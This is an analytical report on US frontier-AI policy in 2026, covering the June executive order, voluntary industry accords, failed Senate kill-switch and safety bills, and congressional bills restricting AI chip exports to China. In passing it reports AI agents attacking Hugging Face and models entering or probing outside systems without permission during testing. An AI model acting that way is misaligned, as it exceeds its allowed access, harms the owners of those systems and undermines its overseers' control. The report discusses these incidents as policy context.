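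The administration denied that it was licensing anything. The order included a disclaimer, and the White House also said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). The denial accurately describes the order's text. According to Just Security, a site on national security law, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing or new statute, and courts would probably have stopped an attempt quickly.

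The critics have the stronger argument about what happened to the two models. But a real licensing system would tell developers what to submit, how officials will judge it and how to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American version arbitrary and notes that it applies only after a model is released. Transformer agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but not in this way.

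The promised framework has not made the rules much clearer. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and kept it secret. Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking to see it two months later.

### From cyber risk to loss of control

Worry about cyberattacks best explains the June measures. Officials had argued for months over whether a check was justified by the danger that advanced models would speed up such attacks, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a Cairo think tank, describes a fear of automated campaigns hitting thousands of systems at once, whereas earlier attacks had needed skilled people for each target.

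The best-known cases of models breaking into outside systems during tests came after the order, so they cannot have prompted it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed more cases in which their models had entered or probed outside systems without permission. Lau and colleagues report that public concern had by then moved from cybersecurity to losing control of AI, and that news of an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger had spread widely online.

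Trump at first blamed the concern on Democrats. On 19 September he promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry. On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The timing suggests he wanted to be seen to respond, but neither he nor his officials gave that reason.

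The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). When reporters asked Trump why the executives could be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and says that it may "over time" make sense to turn the promised steps into law, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

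In early October, after telling agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its vice chairs come from the Defense Department, the federal personnel office and the FTC. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the end of January 2027, but the announcement places no duty on developers.

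Later that month the NSA and two other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The agencies advise developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach, according to the *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This advice addresses the break-ins more directly than the June order does, but like the order, it is voluntary. The FTC's subpoenas legally require OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents on recent incidents and safeguards, but they set no standard for how safe a model has to be.

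### Two bills that Republican senators blocked

While the administration was collecting promises, two senators tried to pass binding rules by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made the first attempt on 16 September with his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would have required a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but let the company decide whether to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky, who had opposed the moratorium in 2025, objected that the requirement was too open-ended. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger, but Kennedy rejected it as a further delay.

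Paul did not mention China in his reported remarks. He told reporters the next day that regulating a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He was objecting to haste and breadth, which a narrower bill that had gone through hearings might have addressed. Kennedy doubted that his party would support any bill, saying there was "no appetite in my caucus".

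Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the second attempt on 29 September, the day of the accord. Brian Schatz of Hawaii co-sponsored his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would have:

- created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls;
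- given the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release;
- required developers to have safety plans;
- required them to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security.

Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would rather have a role for "independent judges". He also demanded preemption, saying that any federal standards would have to deal with "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". His third objection was the race with China over AI, which he described as economic and ideological. Any one of these objections would have been enough for him to block the bill.

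Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing of models before release in a newspaper article. Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had drafted text that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. But by the end of September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

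### Whether the security label helped

Warner's bill had "security" in its title and a sponsor from the Intelligence Committee, but Cruz still used the China argument against it. The abandoned draft of Trump's order had allowed a 90-day preview, twice as long as the one in Warner's bill, though voluntary. The security label therefore cannot explain the different results. Warner needed the consent of every senator, which Trump did not need to sign an order.

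Despite the label, analysts also used the race objection against the administration. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory, particularly in foreign sales. The point about sales is stronger than the one about innovation. Anthropic could keep developing its next model during the 19 days, so the withdrawal need not have delayed its technical progress by that long. But foreign customers who lose a model overnight have a reason to choose one that Washington cannot switch off, and some of the best alternatives are Chinese. The administration's argument against state laws would also apply to California's SB 53, which has never required a developer to withdraw a model.

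The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made a different argument about China. It pointed out that the Chinese government can veto AI products and control what they output, and argued that an American government that vets models before release could come to resemble it. Officials who can hold up a company's revenue can demand other concessions, including limits on speech. This argument concerns political freedom, so it would apply even if vetting didn't delay developers.

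Supporters of a House bill answered the objection by arguing that safety controls help developers compete. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the government order a shutdown in an emergency. In a statement published by Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He predicted that developers with such controls would release products faster and win customers from their competitors. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to build the controls without a law, and the law would matter mainly for those that would not otherwise build them.

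### What the lack of binding law costs

A developer cannot know in advance whether officials will object to a model, because the threshold is classified and the framework is secret. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules.

The voluntary system leaves gaps in public protection. The order's test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Early access under the order also comes shortly before release, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient", and called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

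In October Anthropic circulated a draft law that would replace some of this discretion. Registered outside evaluators would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model, but only for an imminent, foreseeable danger on the scale of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 defines. The law would have required Commerce to persuade a judge before blocking Fable 5 as unsafe, unless it could still use export controls. AI safety advocates objected that the draft was too weak and would override SB 53 and other state laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and the wording on preemption.

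Any such bill will probably have to wait for the next Congress. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Starting in January, the chairs will be able to subpoena the secret framework.

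## Congress and AI chip sales to China, from the GAIN AI Act to the 2027 defence bill

The export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 are more often used to keep AI chips out of China. Congress has twice tried to tighten the chip controls, against opposition from Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips. In 2025 a bill giving American buyers priority passed the Senate, but negotiators removed it from the final defence bill. Three broader bills got further in 2026. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include them in the next defence bill, but neither chamber had voted on the agreed text, and none was law.

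Both sides appealed to the race with China. Supporters of the bills said that chip sales arm a rival. Opponents said that bans push Chinese buyers to Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, and weaken American companies.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, proposed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Suppose a company could make 100,000 chips of one type in a quarter, and American buyers wanted 90,000 while Chinese buyers wanted 50,000. The company would have had to fill the American orders first, leaving at most 10,000 chips for China. If American buyers had wanted all 100,000, China would have received none. The act would have worked like a ban during a shortage but would hardly have restricted sales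 when chips were plentiful.

This design made it hard to argue that the act would weaken American chipmakers, because it would have kept a chip from China only when an American customer wanted to buy it. The seller might have lost a higher price from a Chinese buyer, and perhaps a customer it wanted to keep, but it would still have sold the chip.

Nvidia fought the act anyway. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to make him abandon it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The White House also lobbied against the act, and negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill, which also left out preemption.

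The Senate passed the defence bill with the GAIN AI Act in it by 77–20 in October 2025. It passed the final version, without the act, by the same margin in December, so neither vote shows how many senators supported the act.

### The January 2026 rule on H200 chips

The month Congress passed the defence bill without GAIN AI, the Trump administration announced it would let China buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's top Blackwell line. It also allowed sales of the MI325X, a roughly comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

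The Commerce Department set the terms in a rule published in January 2026. Officials had previously presumed against granting licences for these chips, but the rule requires them to judge each application on its merits. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers check who uses the chips, to keep the chips from the military. Shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of its American sales. The government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips, though critics question whether that is legal.

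Banks claims that the rule adopted the "core principles" of his act (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The cap on shipments ties China's supply to America's, but it does not put American buyers first. In the example above, the cap alone would have let the company sell 66,000 chips at home and 33,000 to China, leaving 24,000 American orders unfilled. The rule's other conditions would have had to prevent that.

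By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 of these chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, and the Defense Department says all four have ties to the Chinese military. Some of the approved sales may not have taken place. Nvidia described its shipments as limited, and said in November that it had stopped them.

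Khawam had estimated that the cap would allow China nearly 900,000 chips, almost exactly the number officials approved. If that estimate was right, the cap may have limited sales more than the case-by-case review did. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted the certifications would work, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China.

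### How AI OVERWATCH would limit sales

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in response to the new policy. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. The members voted on this bill alone, but a foreign affairs committee may worry about China more than the rest of the House does.

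For chips about as powerful as the H200, the January version would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could then have blocked the sale by passing a joint resolution. For more powerful chips, including Blackwells, the department would have had to refuse every licence.

Congress's power to block a sale is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution. Mast's bill copied the procedure from a law on arms sales. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law since 1976 without stopping a sale. They have had more influence informally, because the State Department tells the relevant committees about a planned arms sale in advance and generally waits if a senior member objects. How much control AI OVERWATCH gave Congress over H200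 sales would depend largely on whether the Commerce Department adopted the same custom.

The outright ban would be stricter, and Mast's version would also have stopped companies from designing chips to get around it. Nvidia had built an earlier chip, the H20, to fall just below the export limits of the time. Under the January text, any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that matched the H200's processing power could not have been sold to China, even if it was much weaker than a Blackwell. As chipmakers retired older products, China would have had fewer and fewer American chips to choose from.

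The January text would also have cancelled existing licences for these chips and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. But it would have let American cloud companies that met security standards send chips to their own data centres in friendly countries without some of the usual licences. This addressed part of the complaint that export controls burden American firms, and it served the opponents' aim of having other countries build on American technology.

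### Opposition from the White House and Nvidia

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the 2025 moratorium, shared a post calling the bill an assault on presidential authority and added, "Correct." That objection concerns who controls exports, not competition with China. It is also legally weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports under statutes that Congress wrote.

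A few days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days of one another. Their posts shared phrases, and two contained the same typo. Several warned that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, "greenlight" chip sales to China. The warning was false, because the bill let Congress block sales but not approve them. Still, it shows that even the bill's critics thought hostility to China would persuade their readers.

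Mast blamed Nvidia and its "paid minions". Nobody has publicly established who organised the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection, but Huang openly opposed the bill. A former congressional staff member told Reuters that Nvidia was considered the biggest opponent of both AI OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). AMD's MI325X falls under the same rule and bill, but the public fight centred on Nvidia.

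### Checking where chips are, and who can make them

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Representatives Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it, and Foster says it left committee unanimously. The version that the Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips carry a "chip security mechanism", a way to verify that nobody has diverted them.

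The department could choose among several methods. In one, the chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres out and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China.

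Another method is to inspect the buyer's premises. The March text called for "periodic" audits, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler who expects an inspection can move the evidence beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't require it. Random or short-notice visits would be harder to prepare for.

Neither method shows who is using a chip. If a Chinese developer rented time on chips in a Singapore data centre, the chips would pass both checks because they are where they should be. In the talks over the defence bill, Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed wording in AI OVERWATCH to restrict such remote access.

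The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so much of the cost would fall on companies outside the United States. Servicing matters because a factory cannot run these machines for long without maintenance. Negotiators softened the servicing restriction from a complete ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China.

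### Into the Senate defence bill

In mid-July 2026 senators put all three measures into the manager's amendment to their defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort. The concessions included shortening the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months.

Banks also changed how he presented AI OVERWATCH. In January, Sacks had treated it as an attack on the President's powers. In July, Banks said it would "reinforce President Trump's policy", because the administration already refused to license the most advanced chips and the bill would make that refusal law. His summary of the Senate version mentions neither the cancellation of existing licences nor the freeze on new ones. The Senate version does require the Commerce Department to certify that exports of less advanced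 chips will not undermine American supply, which revives the aim of GAIN AI. Banks's main argument for the bill was the AI race, whose winner he predicted would "determine the future of global military superiority".

Beijing denounced the move within days (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The defence bill's difficulty getting through Congress was a more serious obstacle. On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on it because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. The House passed its $1.15 trillion version that month by only 216–212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The full Senate had apparently not passed a version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill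 with one from a Senate committee.

### The November reports about Nvidia's chief executive

On 9 November Banks and Warren issued a joint statement saying that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had confirmed a relationship with a woman they described as "a suspected spy for China's intelligence service". They said this made it more urgent to pass AI OVERWATCH and similar bills. The woman had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs advanced chips for Chinese firms to use remotely. Huang stepped down but soon returned as chief executive.

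The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority before exporting advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included a version in its defence bill for fiscal year 2026, which it passed in October 2025. Nvidia opposed the measure, arguing that it would restrict competition and harm American leadership in AI. Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December.

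The affair has little bearing on whether the bills are sound, but evidence of smuggling has much more. Reuters reports that, until the Justice Department brought smuggling charges in 2025, Huang and Nvidia had argued that no such smuggling took place. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, at the hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

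The bills entered the Senate package four months before the affair, so it can't be the reason they were included, but it probably made them harder to remove. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bills, told Reuters that it would now be "costly for the White House to back Nvidia" in a fight with Congress. The administration had helped Nvidia defeat GAIN AI, but by 9 November it had taken no public position on the new bills. The following week it moved to block Chinese companies' remote access to the latest chips.

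The Trump administration did not agree to everything in the bills. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits and that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Trump publicly supported Huang's return.

### How far the bills had got by 6 December 2026

Scott first signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He gave it shortly before opening the hearing with Huang.

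As of 6 December, negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill, which Faisal reported on 4 December could come within days. The House and Senate then had to pass the bill, and Trump had to sign it. The Senate had approved GAIN AI before it was dropped from the final text of an earlier defence bill, so an agreement among leaders is a strong sign that a measure will become law, but not a guarantee. If the defence bill failed, all three measures would lapse when this Congress ended on 3 January 2027.

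The table shows the deadlines that would apply if Trump signed the bill on 20 December and all the reported time limits started that day. The one-year limit comes from the version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed, and the final text may differ.

| Bill | Vote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee | Time limit | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 42–2 | Ban on the most advanced chips for at least 18 months | 20 June 2028 at the earliest |
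| Chip Security Act | Unanimous | Checks on exported chips required within one year | 20 December 2027 |
| MATCH Act | Approved with support from both parties | Allies have 150 days to align their controls | 19 May 2027 |

On these dates, the ban could end seven months before Trump leaves office, so he might have time to allow sales that the law had forbidden. The original two-year ban would have left him only one month.

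### Whether a ban would help Huawei

At the hearing, Scott and Huang agreed that the United States had to win the AI race. Scott said that losing it was "not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), and Huang wrote that America "must win the global AI competition". They disagreed about whether selling chips to China would help or hurt that effort.

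A safety law such as SB 53 puts duties on American developers and may leave their Chinese competitors alone, whereas a chip control is meant to burden Chinese developers. Opponents of chip controls therefore adapt the argument that regulation helps China, saying that the burden would be temporary and would leave China stronger.

Sacks argues that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Their orders would pay for better Chinese chips, while American companies would lose the revenue. Washington would also lose leverage, because it can threaten to cut off a company that depends on Nvidia but not one that uses Huawei. Huang extends this argument to the rest of the world, saying that America is best served when other countries build their AI on American technology. Customers who have written software for one company's chips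 are reluctant to switch, so an early loss of customers could last. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, says the bills could undermine American competitiveness. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, similarly argues that they would harm the chip industry.

The argument assumes that Huawei and other Chinese companies can supply the chips that Nvidia does not, but in early 2026 they were far from able to. Khawam put the cap of nearly 900,000 H200-class chips at roughly twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, which implies domestic output of about 450,000. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than seven times that number to Chinese-linked companies. Applications may overstate what customers would have bought, and the output figure is a forecast, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if both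 figures were well off. A manufacturer that already sells everything it can make cannot sell more when a competitor leaves. It can charge more and invest the money, but new factories take years to build.

Chinese demand for Nvidia chips also suggests that Huawei's chips are either not good enough or hard to get. Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips abroad, and smugglers find it worthwhile to bring more into China. Alibaba's top AI scientist said in January that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years, mainly because of a shortage of computing power.

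The argument is harder to dismiss over a longer period. A guaranteed market would encourage investment in Chinese chips, and Beijing seems to believe that American imports threaten its industry. It told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and it has reportedly made some of them buy domestic chips alongside the H200. These measures support Sacks's claim that sales of American chips take business from Huawei, but they also show why sales may not keep China dependent on them. Beijing can limit imports whenever they begin to hurt its own chipmakers and allow them when it needs computing power. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, told state media in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better" and that the country would keep pursuing its own chips even if it imported Nvidia's.

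The bills also differ in how far the argument applies to them. AI OVERWATCH's ban on the most advanced chips continues a ban that Trump already enforces, so it would send few new customers to Huawei. Stricter review of H200 licences could send some, although Nvidia had already stopped those shipments by late November. The Chip Security Act would take lawful customers away from Nvidia only if buyers disliked the tracking enough to go elsewhere. That is harder to argue since 30 November, when Nvidia announced that overseas companies renting out its chips must adopt software that can track the chips. The MATCH Act would hinder Huawei's growth by limiting the machines its suppliers can buy, but the same argument applies to those machines, since China would have more reason to build its own.

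The claim that bans weaken American companies has some support. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, and Khawam estimates that the bill's ban would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips arrive. Still, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so its plans do not depend on that money. American AI developers would gain from a ban, because they compete with Chinese developers for customers and may compete with them for chips.

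The supporters' claim that sales arm a rival also needs qualifying. If China had received all the approved chips on top of its own output, its supply of chips in this class would have roughly tripled. Khawam thinks the cap allowed enough chips to train models as good as the best American ones of early 2026. China received far fewer, partly because both governments delayed the sales. A chip sold to Alibaba or Tencent does not necessarily reach the military, though neither the seller nor the Commerce Department could easily tell if it did.

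Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, favours banning all AI chip exports to China, which goes further than any of the three bills. Evidence from early 2026 suggests that such a ban would deprive Chinese developers of more computing power than Huawei could replace for some years. Accepting a stronger Huawei later in exchange is reasonable if the next few years will decide the race, but losing the Chinese market for good is a greater concern if the contest lasts decades.

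## Why China hawks and AI safety advocates back the same chip controls

China hawks and AI safety advocates both want to keep advanced American chips out of China, which would protect the American lead in AI, but they want to use that lead differently. The hawks want the United States to use it to win the race. Many safety advocates hope it would give American developers time to be careful, or give Washington something to bargain with. The chip bills serve the hawks' aim directly. The safety case also depends on somebody using the extra time for safety, which none of the bills requires.

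### What the supporters say they want

Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast, the lead sponsors of AI OVERWATCH, base their case on military rivalry with China. "When you're in a war, you don't give your enemy your best weapons," Banks told the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, in June 2026 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *JUST IN*, 2026). Mast said at the same event that any computing power China acquires for civilian use is also available to its army.

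FDD Action, a hawkish lobbying group, gives similar reasons in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It wants to keep the chips from China's military and intelligence services and to serve American buyers first. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, was an original cosponsor of the Senate bill. Democrats make the military argument too. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois told Semafor in January 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party wanted the best chips to modernize its armed forces.

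Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for safety rules at home, but its president, Brad Carson, sounds much like a hawk when he talks about chips. When the three bills entered the Senate's defence package, he said that American leadership in AI was "at risk" if China could get the best chips, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. His statement did not mention losing control of AI. Carson may have been choosing arguments that persuade Republicans, as his group did when it defended states' rights against the moratorium. He may also agree with the hawks about China.

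Anthropic has several motives for supporting chip controls. Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged stricter controls to protect national security. Khawam quotes him comparing chip sales to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The company also supports safety laws at home. But it competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the controls even if it cared about neither security nor safety.

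Senator Elizabeth Warren is harder to classify. She made her name by policing banks and other large companies, and the chip bills would restrain Nvidia, a very powerful one. That probably explains part of her interest, though her November statement with Banks about Nvidia's chief executive concerned Chinese spying.

### One joint letter and several separate endorsements

The best evidence that the two camps cooperate is a letter to senators dated 9 September 2025, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). Carson and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, signed it in support of the GAIN AI Act. They argued mainly about supply. Nvidia had said that chips were not scarce, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just told investors that "everything's sold out".

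The letter calls the act an "America First" measure and does not mention catastrophic risk. So the two groups worked together using an argument that a conservative with no interest in AI safety could accept.

Banks and Warren clearly cooperate as well, since they lead the Senate bill together, but that is an alliance between political parties. Most of the other evidence shows only agreement, since organizations can endorse the same bill without speaking to each other. FDD Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed AI OVERWATCH separately. So did Microsoft, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*.

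### The argument that controls buy time

The safety argument for chip controls has four steps:

1. Training frontier models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce.
2. Controls keep China short of these chips, so the American lead grows.
3. A bigger lead lets American developers slow down and test their models more carefully.
4. Tracking chips also develops the tools for checking a later international agreement.

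Good evidence supports the first step. According to FDD Action, Lin Junyang, who helps lead Alibaba's AI work, has acknowledged that American computing power may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours", or 10 to 100 times as large. Chinese founders also say their main constraint is computing power, rather than money or engineers.

For the second step, FDD Action cites estimates by Chris McGuire, the analyst who favours a complete ban. He estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes another estimate, that export policy could change the American advantage from 30 times China's computing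 power to 1.7 times.

Turning such a ratio into a lead in time takes a further assumption. If the computing power behind the largest models grows g-fold a year and one country has r times as much as the other, the lead in months is

L = 12 × ln r ÷ ln g.

At the growth rate Andreessen Horowitz cited in 2024, 4.1-fold a year, a 30-fold advantage would amount to a lead of about 29 months, and a 1.7-fold advantage to a lead of less than five months. The real lead is probably much shorter than this calculation suggests, because Chinese developers can copy methods and use their chips more efficiently. The forum writer alesziegler, who opposes the controls on safety grounds, mentions estimates that China could match current American models within months if the United States stopped now. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution analysis suggesting that the controls may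 even have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

The third step has the least evidence. In principle, a longer lead should weaken the race objection, because the country ahead can slow down more without falling behind. But politicians may treat the lead as something to protect, as Trump did when he postponed his order on frontier models in May 2026. OpenAI's pause in training that September followed a security incident, and nobody has shown that the lead over China made the decision easier.

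The fourth step is technically plausible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tracking chips through physical inspection or through security mechanisms built into them. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds. In June 2025 the built-in mechanisms were still at least two years away, so an agreement made before they were ready would have needed inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends that governments prepare for a treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by finding out where chips and data centres are and how smugglers operate.

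The Chip Security Act would provide only part of what an agreement binding both countries would need. It covers chips sent abroad, but the agreement would also have to count chips made by Huawei and chips in the United States, so that Beijing could check what American companies were doing there. The act may also be too slow for people who expect superintelligence soon. Rehman complains that some of its deadlines fall after she expects superintelligence to arrive, and that a May 2025 version had shorter ones.

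### Whether chip controls are a safety measure

Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that export controls are a safety measure because the danger grows as more people control powerful AI, and the controls keep that number down. It replies to Zilan Qian, who argued that calling export controls "AI safety" damages the cause of safety in China and elsewhere. Silicon Ranch concedes that controls create winners and losers, and people who agree that few should hold such power can still disagree about who should hold it.

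Limiting the number of developers could reduce some risks, including misuse by the Chinese government, but it does nothing about the developers that remain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, so no limit on chip sales to China would have stopped them. A law such as SB 53 at least puts duties on the company whose model might escape.

Chip controls therefore count as a safety measure only if American developers are safer than Chinese ones, or if somebody will use the time gained to work on safety. Alesziegler doubts both. He expects superintelligence to go badly whichever country builds it, though he admits that his case is "far from ironclad".

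Some critics also think safety was an early motive that rivalry displaced. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that the concern in 2021 and 2022 was about misuse of advanced AI in general, but that it turned into a policy of slowing China, beginning with the chip controls of October 2022.

### The argument that controls make the race worse

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China and the United States both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence. Even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep describing a race. China hawks do so constantly, as when Mast, speaking at the Hudson Institute, called America the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain". Safety advocates who want restraint from Beijing are helping to pass bills that the hawks defend in this language.

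After the three bills entered the Senate package, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, Chow reports. Embassies protest about many things, though, and the statement does not show that the controls changed how fast China develops AI.

Alesziegler's more original objection is that China would probably refuse a deal that left it permanently behind, so a pause would have to let China catch up or make the United States step back. The larger the American lead, the more Washington would give up by agreeing to equality. He suggests this may be why the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

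Supporters can reply that the controls give Washington leverage, since it could offer to lift them in return for restraint. Alesziegler answers that a deal also requires trust, which he considers scarcer than leverage. He would offer China an agreement first and impose controls only if it refused, so that Beijing knew what would end them. Neither President Joe Biden nor Trump has linked the controls to an agreement to slow down, so the controls have been poor leverage for that purpose so far. But lifting them without a deal would give away a possible concession.

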